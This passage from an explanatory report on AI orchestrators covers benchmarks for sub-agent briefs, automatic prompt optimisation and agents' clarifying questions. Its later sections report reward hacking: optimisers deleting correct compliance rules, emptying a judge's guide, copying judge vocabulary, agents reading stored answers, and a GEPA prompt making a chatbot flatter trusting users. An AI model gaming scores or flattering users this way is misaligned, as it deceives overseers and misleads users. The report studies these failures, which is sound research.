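| Claude Sonnet 5 | 35.0% | 16.4% | 25.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 10.0% | 13.9% |

The 17.2% average is low partly because the 33 models include several small, cheap ones and partly because the pass rule is very strict. When Claude Opus 4.8 listed the pieces, it included 95.3% of what the agents needed, and 94.3% of what it included was correct, but it passed only 17.7% of the time. The published figures imply about 13 required placements per scenario. If errors were independent, a model that gets each placement right 95% of the time would get all 13 right in only about half of its attempts,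 and leaks would lower the pass rate further.

Even so, few users would be happy with the number of leaks. Sun and colleagues report an average leakage rate of 217.9% for the listing format. The rate is the number of leaks per scenario, so a model put an average of about 2.2 pieces of information in the wrong place each time. The decoy accounts for about a third of these leaks, and the rest gave one agent information meant for another.

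Separating the two kinds of leak changes how the leading models compare. In the listing format, GPT-5.5 had a leakage rate of 49.1%, with only 2.3 points from the decoy. Claude Fable 5's rate was 39.5%, with 38.2 points from the decoy. Fable 5 therefore passed on useless tips quite often but almost never gave one agent another's information, while GPT-5.5 leaked such information the equivalent of nearly once every two scenarios. Fable 5 might be the safer choice for the charity director, despite its much lower pass rate, but the researchers don't publish the same breakdown for the written prompts.

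The decoy also explains much of the decline from GPT-5.5 to the newer GPT-5.6 Sol. When listing the pieces, both models included about 96% of what the agents needed, but Sol passed the decoy tip to a sub-agent about once per scenario. This may be a habit that a short instruction could correct, though the researchers didn't test that.

### What the models got wrong

The most obvious omission was shared background, the description of the overall task that several agents need. Across 27 of the models, agents that produced work lacked it in 12.1% to 38.7% of cases and reviewers in 17.3% to 44.9%, depending on how the team was organized. Teams of a dispatcher, a coder and a reviewer had the worst result. Similarly, with the charity's first brief, the analyst knew what to calculate but not what the calculation was for.

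Besides adding clutter, leaks between agents can undermine the work. In an example from Sun and colleagues, a software team's reviewer has private tests for the coder's work. If the orchestrator also gives those tests to the coder, the coder can write a program that passes them without solving the intended problem.

Models also gave agents instructions for files that belonged to other agents. In one pattern of five agents, one pair writes and reviews a plan in PLAN.md, and another pair does the same for a solution in SOLUTION.md. The instructions for handling the two files share most of their words, and models sent these instructions to the wrong agents at rates of 23.7% and 26.6%. An agent that follows the wrong instruction could overwrite another's work or wait for a file that no agent is writing. In a similar pattern with several candidates working in parallel, the rates were 0.7% and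 7.6%, so the problem depends heavily on how the team is set up.

Some models also made the mistake of putting the instruction to read a file inside the file itself, where an agent would see it only after opening the file. The researchers call this a bootstrap paradox and give no figure for how often it happened. They put needless prohibitions in the same category, because forbidding something the agent would never have considered may draw attention to it. The director's rule about names isn't needless, since an analyst working with donor records could easily include them.

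Sun and colleagues tried a few ways to improve the written prompts, mainly on small models:

- Showing the model a solved example raised the pass rate of Gemini 3.5 Flash by 80 percentage points for teams of two agents and by 30 for teams of three. It made little or no difference for teams of five, and two other small models never passed with or without an example.
- Asking the model to list what each agent needed, and why, before writing the prompts didn't raise the pass rate of any of the three small models. Gemini leaked the decoy much less often, but the other two leaked it more.
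- Giving GPT-5.5 more time to reason did not reliably help. It passed 63.3% of a smaller set at medium effort and 53.3% at both low and high effort. With 30 scenarios in the set, the gap is equivalent to only three of them.

The researchers conclude that people shouldn't assume that generated prompts keep information where it belongs, and should inspect them before use.

### What the scores leave open

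PerspectiveGap tests only the prompts and doesn't run the sub-agents, so its results don't measure how often a leaked tip or a missing description would have spoiled the work. A capable agent might ignore the tip or find the description in a project file. But it can't recover the charity director's decision unless someone wrote that decision down where the agent can look.

The researchers also wrote the answer key themselves. All five checked it for consistency, but they did not measure whether outsiders would agree with it. Some of their choices are debatable. In the optimisation scenario, for example, the theorist's reviewer gets the theorist's list of mathematical tools to help it judge the analysis. The coder's reviewer does not get the rule that the coder should keep its solution file lean, although that rule could help it judge the file. A model that gave the coder's reviewer this rule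 would fail the whole scenario.

A different problem with text matching is that it can miss a good paraphrase that shares too few words with the original. Claude Sonnet 5 included 94.4% of the required pieces when it listed them but only 57.6% when it wrote the prompts. It may have left out many pieces or reworded them too much for the program to recognise. The close agreement with human labels suggests that such mistakes are uncommon overall, but Sun and colleagues acknowledge the risk. Rewording can't explain GPT-5.4's fall from 25.5% to 2.3%, because its written prompts still included over 95% of the required pieces. It failed because it copied in too much else, including the decoy.

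High scores from future models will also call for caution, because those models may have been trained on the test's answers. Bud Ecosystem's *Dataset Card for PerspectiveGap*, a copy of the description published with the test, shows that the answers are available alongside the questions. It includes a request that developers not train models on them, but developers could ignore it.

Results for newer models are limited. A June 2026 copy of the *PerspectiveGap Leaderboard* still listed only the original 27 models. The revised paper adds results for the GPT-5.6 family, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, but not for Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra.

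The benchmark *MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models delegate at the right time and to the right kind of sub-agent, but it doesn't score how they word the briefs. It classes 77 of its 166 workplace tasks as suitable for one agent and 89 as worth sharing out. GPT-5.6 Sol called in sub-agents for 93.5% of the tasks that didn't need them. Claude Sonnet 5 did so for only 29.8%, but it failed to delegate 39.3% of the tasks worth sharing.

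Ding and colleagues also gave a smaller model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, their own plan for each task, including which sub-agents to use and what work to give them. The model followed the plans closely. On the tasks it delegated, it succeeded about as often as a single agent and took somewhat fewer steps, but the ones it completed cost more than three times as much. A good division of work therefore did not improve results by itself. The experiment can't show whether better-worded briefs would have helped, because the plans didn't cover how to explain the work to the sub-agents.

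### The effort of writing prompts

Sun and colleagues also offer a rough estimate of how the effort of writing prompts grows with the size of a team. They count *m* role prompts, one for each kind of agent, and *n* handoff protocols, which are the rules about what each agent reads, writes and ignores. The total effort is then

O(*m* + α*n*),

where α is a weight for the work of maintaining a handoff. The O means that the formula describes how effort grows, not how many hours it takes.

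Suppose a handoff takes twice as much work to maintain as a role prompt, so that α is 2. A writer and a reviewer who share one file take 2 + 2 × 1 = 4 units of effort to maintain. The five agents in the optimisation scenario use three files, so if each file counts as one handoff, they take 5 + 2 × 3 = 11. The researchers give no value for α and don't test the formula against real projects, so these numbers only illustrate how handoffs can take more effort than role prompts.

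Sun and colleagues estimate the benefit by adding up the useful runs of each role. If a writer and reviewer go through 10 useful rounds, their two prompts produce 20 useful runs. A specialist that runs only once still needs its own prompt and handoffs. They therefore prefer small teams that repeat a loop of production and criticism, an approach they call Prompt Economy. All their test scenarios contain such loops for the same reason, so the results may not carry over to teams organised in other ways.

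The estimate fits standing prompts that a team writes once and uses many times. An orchestrator may write a brief for a single task and never reuse it, in which case the effort of checking it can't be spread over later runs.

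## Improving instructions automatically against a score

A model can do much of the work of improving a standing prompt if it has example tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. A program tries different versions of the prompt and keeps the ones that score best, which researchers call prompt optimisation. The method suits a specialist's system prompt, the instructions for one stage of a pipeline, or an orchestrator's rules for writing briefs. It is little use for a one-off brief, because the search needs many runs of similar tasks.

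### The basic loop

Most methods follow some version of this loop:

1. A person or a model writes a first prompt.
2. A model follows the prompt on a set of training examples.
3. A program, or another model acting as a judge, scores the answers.
4. A model reads the failures and suggests what in the prompt caused them.
5. It writes one or more revised prompts.
6. The program tries the revisions on separate validation examples and keeps the best.
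7. The loop repeats from step 2 until the budget runs out. The winning prompt then faces a held-out test, on examples that played no part in the search.

The last step matters because the program chose the winning prompt for doing well on the validation examples, so its score on them is partly luck. The loop can be small. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) describes one that uses 100 to 300 examples, split equally between training and validation, and runs for at most three rounds.

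Early methods had only parts of the loop. Automatic Prompt Engineer, or APE (Zhou and colleagues, 2022), generated instructions and selected the best. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced OPRO, which shows the model its earlier prompts with their scores and asks for a better one. One of the prompts it found for Google's PaLM 2 began "Take a deep breath". The scores showed which prompts had worked, but not what had gone wrong with the others.

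Systems with several steps are harder to improve because a wrong final answer could come from any step's prompt. *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) introduced MIPRO, which searches for instructions and worked examples for all the steps together. It uses a statistical model to predict which combinations will score well. MIPRO beat the methods it was compared with on five of seven programs, by up to 13% in accuracy. Later methods have often been compared with its successor, MIPROv2.

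### How GEPA searches

GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto; Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) makes more use of the failures. It starts from the observation that a model's run leaves a readable record of its reasoning, tool calls and results, most of which a score alone omits.

GEPA begins with a system of one or more simple prompts and splits the training examples into a feedback set and a selection set. In each round it picks one version of the system from a pool, picks one prompt within it, and runs that version on a few feedback examples. The scoring function returns a number and, when possible, text such as a compiler's error message or the requirements an answer missed. A model reads the prompt, the record of the run, the score and the text, then rewrites the prompt to address the likely cause of any failures. GEPA runs the new version on the same few examples. If the score improves, GEPA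 adds the version to the pool and scores it on the whole selection set. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the version with the highest average score on that set.

GEPA doesn't always revise the version with the highest average. Suppose three versions of a prompt for answering customers' emails score as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Version | Refund | Delivery | Exchange | Complaint | Average |
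|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.63 |

GEPA chooses which version to revise from those that score best on at least one example. A leads on three emails and B on one, so GEPA picks A three times out of four and B the rest of the time. It never picks C, even though C has a higher average than B, because A does at least as well as C on every email. A search that always revised the version with the best average would pick A every time and might never find instructions that handle complaints. On four tasks with the small model Qwen3 8B, GEPA's rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always revising the best version and 5.1 for keeping the top four.

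One of the published prompts belongs to a system that answers questions by searching twice. The original prompt for the second search told the model only to produce a query from the question and a summary of the first results. GEPA's version, about a page long, explains that the query should find documents the first search missed, warns against rephrasing the original question, and suggests looking for a wider region if the summary covers only one parish. The original prompt named the inputs and the output but, like the charity's first brief, left out the purpose, which GEPA added by reading failed searches.

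Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with MIPROv2 and with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. GRPO adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it that determine its responses, and doesn't change the prompt. The table gives average scores across six tasks, including mathematics, following instructions and answering questions from several documents.

| Model | Starting prompts | MIPROv2 | GRPO | GEPA |
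|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 45.2 | 47.8 | 48.9 | 54.9 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 53.0 | 58.7 | not run | 65.2 |

GRPO had 24,000 runs for each task, while GEPA had between about 1,800 and 7,100 and used most of them to compare versions of its prompts. GRPO scored higher on AIME, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, by 38% to 32%, a difference of about two problems. On three of the six tasks, Qwen3 8B scored lower with MIPROv2's prompts than with its starting prompts. The prompts GEPA wrote for Qwen3 8B also raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by nine points, so a developer may be able to tune prompts on a cheap model and use them on a better one.

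Later work is less favourable to GEPA. According to Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Chang and Chen found that a simpler prompt search was competitive and that GRPO was ahead on some tasks. GEPA can also fail to recover from a bad first prompt. In *Reflection in the Dark*, Liu, Xia and colleagues gave it a defective one for school mathematics problems, and accuracy fell from 23.81% to 13.50%.

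### When rewriting erases what the prompt had learned

A model that repeatedly rewrites a long prompt can shorten it drastically. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a case with Dynamic Cheatsheet, a method in which a model keeps a growing set of notes on how to do its tasks. The tasks came from AppWorld, a benchmark of errands in simulated email and other everyday apps. At step 60, the notes were 18,282 tokens long and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model rewrote them as 122 tokens, and accuracy dropped to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the model had scored without notes.

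This collapse is a single case, and Dynamic Cheatsheet scored 65.5% in the paper's main results, slightly above the score without notes. Such collapses may therefore be uncommon or temporary. But this one happened in one step, and a developer who saved only the latest version would have lost everything the model had collected.

Zhang and colleagues' own method, ACE, stores the instructions as separate items so that it doesn't have to rewrite the whole text. Each item has an identifier and a count of how often it helped or harmed. One copy of the model attempts a task, a second draws lessons from the attempt, and a third turns the lessons into new or amended items. Ordinary code merges these into the collection, and another step removes duplicates.

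On AppWorld, ACE raised an agent's average score from 42.4% to 59.4%, while GEPA reached 46.4%. ACE also needed a quarter as many runs as GEPA. Without correct answers to learn from, ACE still reached 57.2%, because the agent could see whether its code had worked. Labelling financial documents gave less feedback of this kind. On one such test, ACE without correct answers scored 67.3% when it learned as it went, below the unaided model's 70.7%, apparently because it had learned some wrong lessons.

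The two groups disagree about how long a prompt should be. Agrawal and colleagues count brevity as an advantage, since GEPA's prompts were up to 9.2 times shorter than MIPROv2's and cheaper to run. Zhang and colleagues argue that preferring short prompts loses the details an agent needs, though they accept that concise advice works better for some tasks, including HotpotQA, the question-answering test that GEPA's search prompt comes from. AppWorld involves many apps with their own rules, so it isn't surprising that a long list of specific advice helped there.

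### Training the orchestrator itself

Reinforcement learning can also teach an orchestrator to delegate. The orchestrator attempts many tasks, a reward scores each attempt, and training makes the choices behind high-scoring attempts more likely. This may suit skills that are hard to put into words, such as judging when to ask for help, which Cognition hoped to train its smaller model to do. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of such methods, divides delegation into five decisions: when to start a sub-agent, which one to use, how to communicate with it, how to combine the results, and when to stop.

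The clearest public example in the survey is Agent Swarm, which the Chinese company Moonshot built on its Kimi K2.5 model. Moonshot trained it with a method called Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning and reports that it can coordinate up to 100 sub-agents across 1,500 steps. For the next version, K2.6, the company reports limits of 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps. These figures measure the system's scale and are weak evidence of the quality of its briefs. OpenAI and Anthropic have described how their coding agents delegate, but have not disclosed whether they train that behaviour with reinforcement learning.

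Zhang uses Moonshot's reward as an example of a reward with several parts. Besides the final answer, an orchestrator's reward can cover the time it saved by working in parallel, whether it split the task correctly, and how well it combined the results. Each part creates a different bad incentive. An orchestrator rewarded for parallel work could start sub-agents it doesn't need, as Anthropic's early research system did even without such a reward. One rewarded only for the final answer may never delegate often enough to learn to do it well.

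It is also hard to tell which choices led to a good result. If a team of ten agents succeeds, the reward may reinforce a careless brief along with nine good ones. Only two of the 84 works in Zhang's hand-picked collection attach the training signal to individual messages, and only one of those estimates how a different message would have changed the result. A brief is one such message, so most of these methods can improve its wording only indirectly. Zhang also found no method that explicitly trains an orchestrator to decide when to stop, which Anthropic's early agents did badly.

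### Comparisons with human-written prompts

Most of the direct evidence that models write better prompts than people comes from 2022 and 2023. Besides their result on 24 simple tasks, Zhou and colleagues reported that APE's instructions matched or beat human ones on 17 of 21 harder tasks. OPRO's best prompts beat human-designed ones by up to 8% on school mathematics and up to 50% on a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Newer models have long since replaced the ones used in these studies.

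GEPA's results don't settle whether it writes better prompts for newer models than people do, because its starting prompts were deliberately simple. The second search started from a one-line prompt, which was unlikely to be an expert's best attempt. A fair comparison would have to give a skilled person the same examples and failures, and a similar amount of time.

In *TextReg*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that a short human-written prompt often outscored automatically tuned ones. They compared a standard request to reason step by step with prompts that two methods, TextGrad and REVOLVE, had tuned on three-object logic puzzles and school mathematics. They tested all the prompts on puzzles with five or seven objects and on other arithmetic problem sets, using four small models. TextGrad's prompts scored below the plain request in 14 of the 24 comparisons, and REVOLVE's scored below it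 in all six comparisons with one model, Phi-3.5 Mini.

Fu and colleagues blame overfitting, in which a prompt gathers rules that fit its training examples and little else. For a counting task, "list each item before counting" is a broad rule, while "count tomatoes as vegetables" helps only when tomatoes appear. They describe the resulting waste as

inefficiency = length in tokens × (1 − average scope),

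where scope runs from 0 to 1 and measures how widely the rules apply. A 500-token prompt with an average scope of 0.9 has an inefficiency of 50. If the search expands it to 1,500 tokens of narrower rules with a scope of 0.4, the figure rises to 900. Nobody can measure scope exactly, so in their own method, TextReg, a model judges whether each edit has made the rules narrower and asks for a more general version if it has. This improved accuracy by up to 11.8 points over TextGrad.

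In this comparison, the automatic methods tuned their prompts on a fifth model, so some of the loss may come from changing models. Fu and colleagues also didn't test GEPA, whose prompts did carry over from one model to another. Still, the study shows that the usual safeguard, a held-out test, can miss overfitting when it comes from the same source as the training examples. A prompt may do well on new three-object puzzles and still fail on puzzles with seven. Small training sets make overfitting more likely because a score on a few examples may be a poor guide to performance on others, as *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) points out.

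A better score doesn't prove that the new instructions are correct. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) traces how one successful prompt for a logic task developed and finds that the search improved the prompt's performance by adding incorrect instructions.

### Limits that the score leaves out

Prompt optimisation looks for the prompt *p* with the highest average score over *N* examples:

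(1/*N*) × [*s*(*p*, 1) + *s*(*p*, 2) + … + *s*(*p*, *N*)],

where *s*(*p*, 1) is the score for the first example, and so on. Whatever the person wants can influence the choice only if it changes *s*.

Suppose the charity director wants a standing prompt for monthly donation reports, and the score is the share of correct figures. One version forbids donors' names and gets 80% of the figures right. Another drops the rule, matches donors by name across files, and gets 90%. The search keeps the second version because it scores higher, and leaving out names adds nothing to the score. If any report containing a name scored zero, the search would keep the first version instead.

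A model can learn to respect such a limit if the score includes it. One of GEPA's six test tasks, PUPA, measures whether a system can delegate while protecting private information, and GEPA raised GPT-4.1 Mini's score on it from 78.6 to 94.5. Optimization has the opposite effect on the director's rule when the score doesn't measure it.

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026) reports several failures from months of running prompt optimisation on contracts, compliance reviews and code. In the failure most like the charity example, a data-loading fault reversed some of the human reviewers' decisions. The optimiser then deleted correct compliance rules from the prompt because the answers matched the faulty labels better without them.

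Another search was meant to bring a judge's ratings of code closer to reference ratings on a five-point scale. The optimiser replaced the judge's entire marking guide with a placeholder. The judge stopped giving ratings, so the testing program filled in a 3 for everything. This happened to reduce the average error against the reference ratings from 0.96 to 0.92, so the program selected the empty prompt.

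In a third case, a revised prompt copied the vocabulary that a judge preferred in explanations. The share of explanations the judge passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system was no more precise at finding defects. Wahi also found agents reading stored answers on 47 contract tasks. They passed all 47, but passed 68.1% once they could no longer see the answers.

One engineer observed all of this in his own systems, on sets of 9 to 100 cases, and the pass rates come from single runs. His reports show that ordinary mistakes in labels and software can lead to worse instructions without anyone trying to cheat, but not how often such failures happen elsewhere.

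Prompt search can also produce instructions that weaken safety. In *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, Biddulph and colleagues ran GEPA with deliberately exploitable rewards. In one setting, simulated users described mistaken or speculative beliefs, and the reward favoured agreeing with users who had trusted a chatbot's advice in the past. GEPA produced a prompt that told the model to check each user's history, correct the sceptical users, and tell the trusting ones that their beliefs were true. Because the flaw was deliberate, this doesn't show that ordinary scores produce such prompts, but a company that scored a chatbot by how much users liked its answers could create a similar incentive by accident.

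*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) found the same pattern in AI safety tests that keep a second score hidden. Optimising the visible reward reliably raised it, but performance on the hidden safety objective did not improve and sometimes got worse.

One advantage of prompts over weights is that people can read them. Biddulph and colleagues removed the harmful instructions from GEPA's prompts and generally kept the legitimate gains. Reinforcement learning reached higher rewards than any of the prompts in two of their three settings, but the strategies it learned were harder to see. Reading a prompt isn't always enough to catch the problem, however, because innocent-looking remnants of a deleted instruction sometimes still caused some of the bad behaviour. Agrawal and colleagues also ran GEPA in reverse, to find a prompt that made a model fail. The resulting prompt added trivia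 about honey, the Nile and dolphins to a normal request, and GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on competition mathematics fell from 76% to 10%. In most answers, the model had copied the placeholder for the final answer instead of replacing it with a number.

Wahi addresses this by giving the judge less authority. In his current system, one model diagnoses failures, another drafts a small edit, and a third reviews it, but none of them can apply the edit or see the held-out cases. Fixed checks can reject an edit the reviewer approved, and the reviewer can't overrule them. Wahi also plants test cases with deliberately wrong reference answers, so an agent whose answers match them has probably seen the reference answers.

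A fixed check could also protect the director's rule by rejecting any prompt that omits it or any report that contains a name, but whoever writes the check has to know about the rule. If the model that writes the prompt also writes the tests, it can leave the same requirement out of both.

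## From a person's request to a working agent: missed questions and self-written tests

Prompt-search programs start with example tasks and a scoring rule, but a client who wants an agent often has neither. Somebody has to ask what the client needs, write the agent, test it and decide when it is good enough. Two benchmarks from 2026 give this whole job to a model, the builder.

### Seven business tasks

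Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) at the company Uniphore tested seven models as builders in *AppSci-Bench*, using tasks that resemble ordinary business projects. The builder has to produce an agent that checks suppliers' invoices, reviews contracts, answers managers' questions from a customer database, turns recorded calls into structured notes, makes slides, handles airline bookings or helps a bank's customers.

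Another model plays the business user. It knows the company's policies but starts with a broad description and reveals details only when the builder asks. In the invoice task, the description omits the rule for which invoices a person should stop and review. The sample data also lacks examples of several kinds of fault, so the builder can't work out the rule without asking. When the builder submits its agent, the researchers run it on a held-out test of 10 to 97 items.

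The researchers built AppSci-Agent, in which an orchestrator interviews the user and briefs a coding sub-agent that has not seen the interview. They also ran two Claude models in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex, and let those products organise the work their own way.

The main score rewards models that build a good agent every time. Each model builds three agents for a task, and only the lowest of their three scores on each test item counts:

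(1/*N*) × [*m*(1) + *m*(2) + … + *m*(*N*)],

where *N* is the number of test items and *m*(1) is the lowest score on the first item. Suppose three agents each check three invoices (the numbers are invented):

| Invoice | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

The agents average 0.83, 0.70 and 0.80, but the final score is only (0.8 + 0.2 + 0.6) ÷ 3 = 0.53. If one agent had failed to run, every lowest score would be zero, and so would the final score. The researchers also run each agent three times and average over the possible combinations, which reduces the effect of chance.

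Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code scored highest, at 59.1%. The same model scored 55.7% in AppSci-Agent, but Claude Code used about twice as many tokens when both had the same instructions to test and improve the agent. GPT-5.5 scored at most 33.3%. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored zero because, for every task, at least one of its three agents failed, though the average across all its agents was about 10%.

### Questions the builders did not ask

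For each task, Srivastava and colleagues listed the facts a builder needed to get from the user. Opus 5 got 65% of them, more than any other model, followed by Kimi K3 with 60% and Opus 4.8 with 59%. People doing the same job got 83%.

The human figure comes from only 14 attempts, two people per task, and one interview transcript was unusable. People had a suggested limit of four hours and could use Claude Code with Opus 4.8, so the comparison is between a model working alone and a person working with a model. People typically questioned the user more than 20 times and kept going back while they built, whereas the model tended to ask its questions first and then build.

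Better interviews did not make the people's agents much better. Averaged over the seven tasks, their agents scored 0.58, compared with 0.54 for the agents Opus 4.8 built alone. In contract review, both participants obtained every fact on the list, but their agents scored only 0.66 and 0.43. The answer key may be part of the reason. When the researchers had a model check it, only 28 of the 50 contract answers followed from the policy documents, so even a perfect interview might not lead to a perfect score.

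Across the models, builds that obtained more facts tended to score higher on the same task, with a correlation of 0.34. Most of this correlation seems to reflect general ability, because stronger models both ask more and build better. Within groups of similar strength, the correlation was −0.12 for weak models, −0.15 for the middle group and +0.29 for strong models.

A more direct experiment removed the interview and gave Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 all the specifications at the start. Their scores rose in all four comparisons, by 6.8 to 19.8 points. The experiment did not test whether these gains exceeded the normal variation between builds. If the gains are real, missed questions lowered scores by a fair amount but explain only part of the shortfall, since Opus 5 reached just 62.5% even with all the specifications.

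*τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), a test from the company Sierra and Princeton University, found that builders asked even fewer questions. They had to produce customer-service agents from the records a business might keep, such as handbooks, emails, support chats and screenshots. In some of the 53 tasks, a simulated client also had requirements that appeared in none of the records. The best builder, again Opus 5 in Claude Code, produced agents that passed 23.9% of the held-out conversations. Reference agents passed 82.2%, but one of the researchers had written them with a model's help while knowing the right answers.

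Two-thirds of the tasks concern a bank with almost 3,000 separate policy facts. Opus 5 scored 5.9% on these tasks and between 48% and 73% in the other three fields. On the bank's full set of records, each builder that Shi and colleagues examined searched by keyword and opened fewer than 80 of about 1,700 files. Much of the low overall score therefore came from documents the builders had but didn't read.

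Only 0.3% of the builders' tool calls went to talking to the client. On the tasks where the client held requirements, builds that asked nothing averaged 0.16, and those that asked four or more questions averaged 0.50. This comparison mixes different models and tasks, so it can't show that the questions caused the whole difference. In some individual runs, though, asking would have helped. One builder wrote its open questions in a planning file and never sent them. Another searched three times for a memo that the records mentioned, then called the gap "inherent to the task", although the client would have supplied the missing figure, $2,500, if asked.

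Every question Shi and colleagues observed followed a visible problem in the records, such as two conflicting documents or a reference to something missing. A builder that asks only in such cases would not learn that the shop owner has trade customers, because nothing in her request suggests it.

### When to ask, and what it costs

*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) starts from the idea that a question can be valued by how much its answer improves the result. Suppose there is a 30% chance that an agent has misunderstood which year a report should cover, and that the mistake would waste an hour. A question that settles the year saves 18 minutes on average, so it is worth asking if the interruption takes less of the person's time than that. Some questions are also useful because their answers allow a better second question.

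In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues at Scale AI (2026) say that an agent's questions interrupt the person and delay the work, and that asking too many reduces the person's trust in the agent. They removed important details from tasks that models could already do, then compared results with and without a tool for questioning a simulated user. The table shows how often each model completed a task at least once in three tries, for 100 altered tasks that used various online tools.

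| Model | Attempts in which it asked | Success without asking | Success when it could ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 47% | 78% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42% | 74% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 46% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44% | 65% |

All five models gained a lot, but none matched its success rate on the complete tasks, which was between 87% and 100%. GPT-5.2 asked most often but gained less than half as much per question as the others. Asking often helped more on programming tasks, where GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of attempts and improved from 69% to 91%. Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11% of attempts and stayed at 79%, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

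A short note in the system prompt changed how often a model asked questions. When Pu and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 that the user was waiting to answer questions and that it should not guess, it asked 266 questions over 300 attempts, and its score for partial progress rose by 25.6 points. When they described the user as very busy and told the model to interrupt only to prevent a factual failure, it asked 124 questions and its score rose by 16.7 points. A person who tells an orchestrator not to bother them may therefore get noticeably worse work.

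Vague wording could also do more harm than missing information. If a task referred to "the file" without naming it, agents often picked one and carried on confidently. When the researchers deleted the reference, an agent was sometimes more likely to notice the gap and ask. An orchestrator therefore has reason to mark an unknown in a brief as unknown instead of using a general phrase.

The value of an answer also depends on when it arrives. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, express the limit as

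*V*(*t*) ≤ *V*(0) × [1 − *C*(*t*)],

where *V*(0) is what the answer would have been worth at the start, and *C*(*t*) is the share of the work so far that already depends on the missing information. If 80% of the work depends on a wrong guess, the answer can recover at most a fifth of its original value.

To test this, the researchers gave agents the missing information at fixed points during a task, whether or not the agents had asked for it. On the tool-using tasks, agents that never learned the goal succeeded 40% of the time. Agents that learned it a tenth of the way through succeeded 78% of the time, compared with 50% at three tenths and 39% at seven tenths. Information about which data to use stayed helpful until about halfway. The researchers warn in their summary that any answer after the midpoint is worse than none, but in their own programming tasks, agents that learned about a rule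 or limit very late still succeeded 68% of the time, against 56% for those that never learned it. Some of these results are based on only a few tasks.

Gulati and colleagues also observed 300 sessions in which models were free to ask questions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of them, Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through and Sonnet 50%, which is late if the goal is unclear. Delegation can make this worse, because a Claude Code sub-agent that can raise a question only by ending its run will often do so after most of the work is done. It therefore makes sense for the orchestrator to settle the goal with the person before it writes any briefs.

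Researchers have also tried to make models better at asking questions. Earlier tests from 2025, such as QuestBench, mostly used short tasks. In one, the model had to ask for a single missing fact. According to Pu and colleagues, Zhang and Choi found in the same year that clarifying just 10% of ambiguous cases could double the gain in performance. Telling a model to ask when necessary doesn't seem to work well. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that models prompted this way either asked about everything or asked questions too vague to recover what was missing. They trained a model with two rewards, one for asking only when a request is ambiguous and one for asking questions whose answers make the correct solution more likely.

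*Asking What Matters* (2026) trained a model to prefer questions that are relevant to the task and that a user can answer. The model matched GPT-5's result of 36.8% on incomplete programming requests while asking an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. All these agent experiments used simulated users to answer the questions, whereas real users may be slow, wrong or unsure what they want.

### Requests that change along the way

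People also change their minds. Suppose the shop owner asks the agent to show prices in whole pounds and hide discontinued products, but later decides to keep the pence and leave those products visible. An agent that reads the whole conversation has to work out which requests still hold.

*When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark for this, called IntentFlux. It turns each of 125 tasks in programming, mathematics, databases, summarising and tool use into a conversation in which a simulated user adds, replaces and withdraws requirements. Obeying a withdrawn requirement always changes the grade. The final message asks for the answer without repeating what the user now wants.

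Eight models completely solved between 58% and 64% of the tasks when they received the final request in a single message. In the conversations with the most changes to the requirements, they solved between 18% and 26%. Conversation length alone doesn't explain the drop. Qwen3.5-122B averaged 0.778 with a single message, 0.469 when the requirements changed during the conversation, and 0.734 in an equally long conversation in which nothing changed.

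Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss to old requests that continue to influence the answer. This explanation is consistent with the study's design, but the scores don't measure how often it happened. When they read individual runs, they found that agents often did leave out a requirement the user had deleted. In tool-use tasks, a common error was putting a new value in the wrong place.

The proposed remedy, StateForge, keeps a list of the requirements that still apply. After each message, a tracking model updates the list and removes any conclusions that depended on a withdrawn request. The program then places the list just before the user's latest message. The results below are for Qwen3.5-122B on conversations of medium difficulty.

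| What the model received | Average score |
|---|---|
| The conversation | 0.367 |
| The conversation, with a running summary | 0.354 |
| The conversation, with StateForge's list | 0.467 |
| The conversation, with a fully correct list | 0.549 |
| Only the final request | 0.778 |

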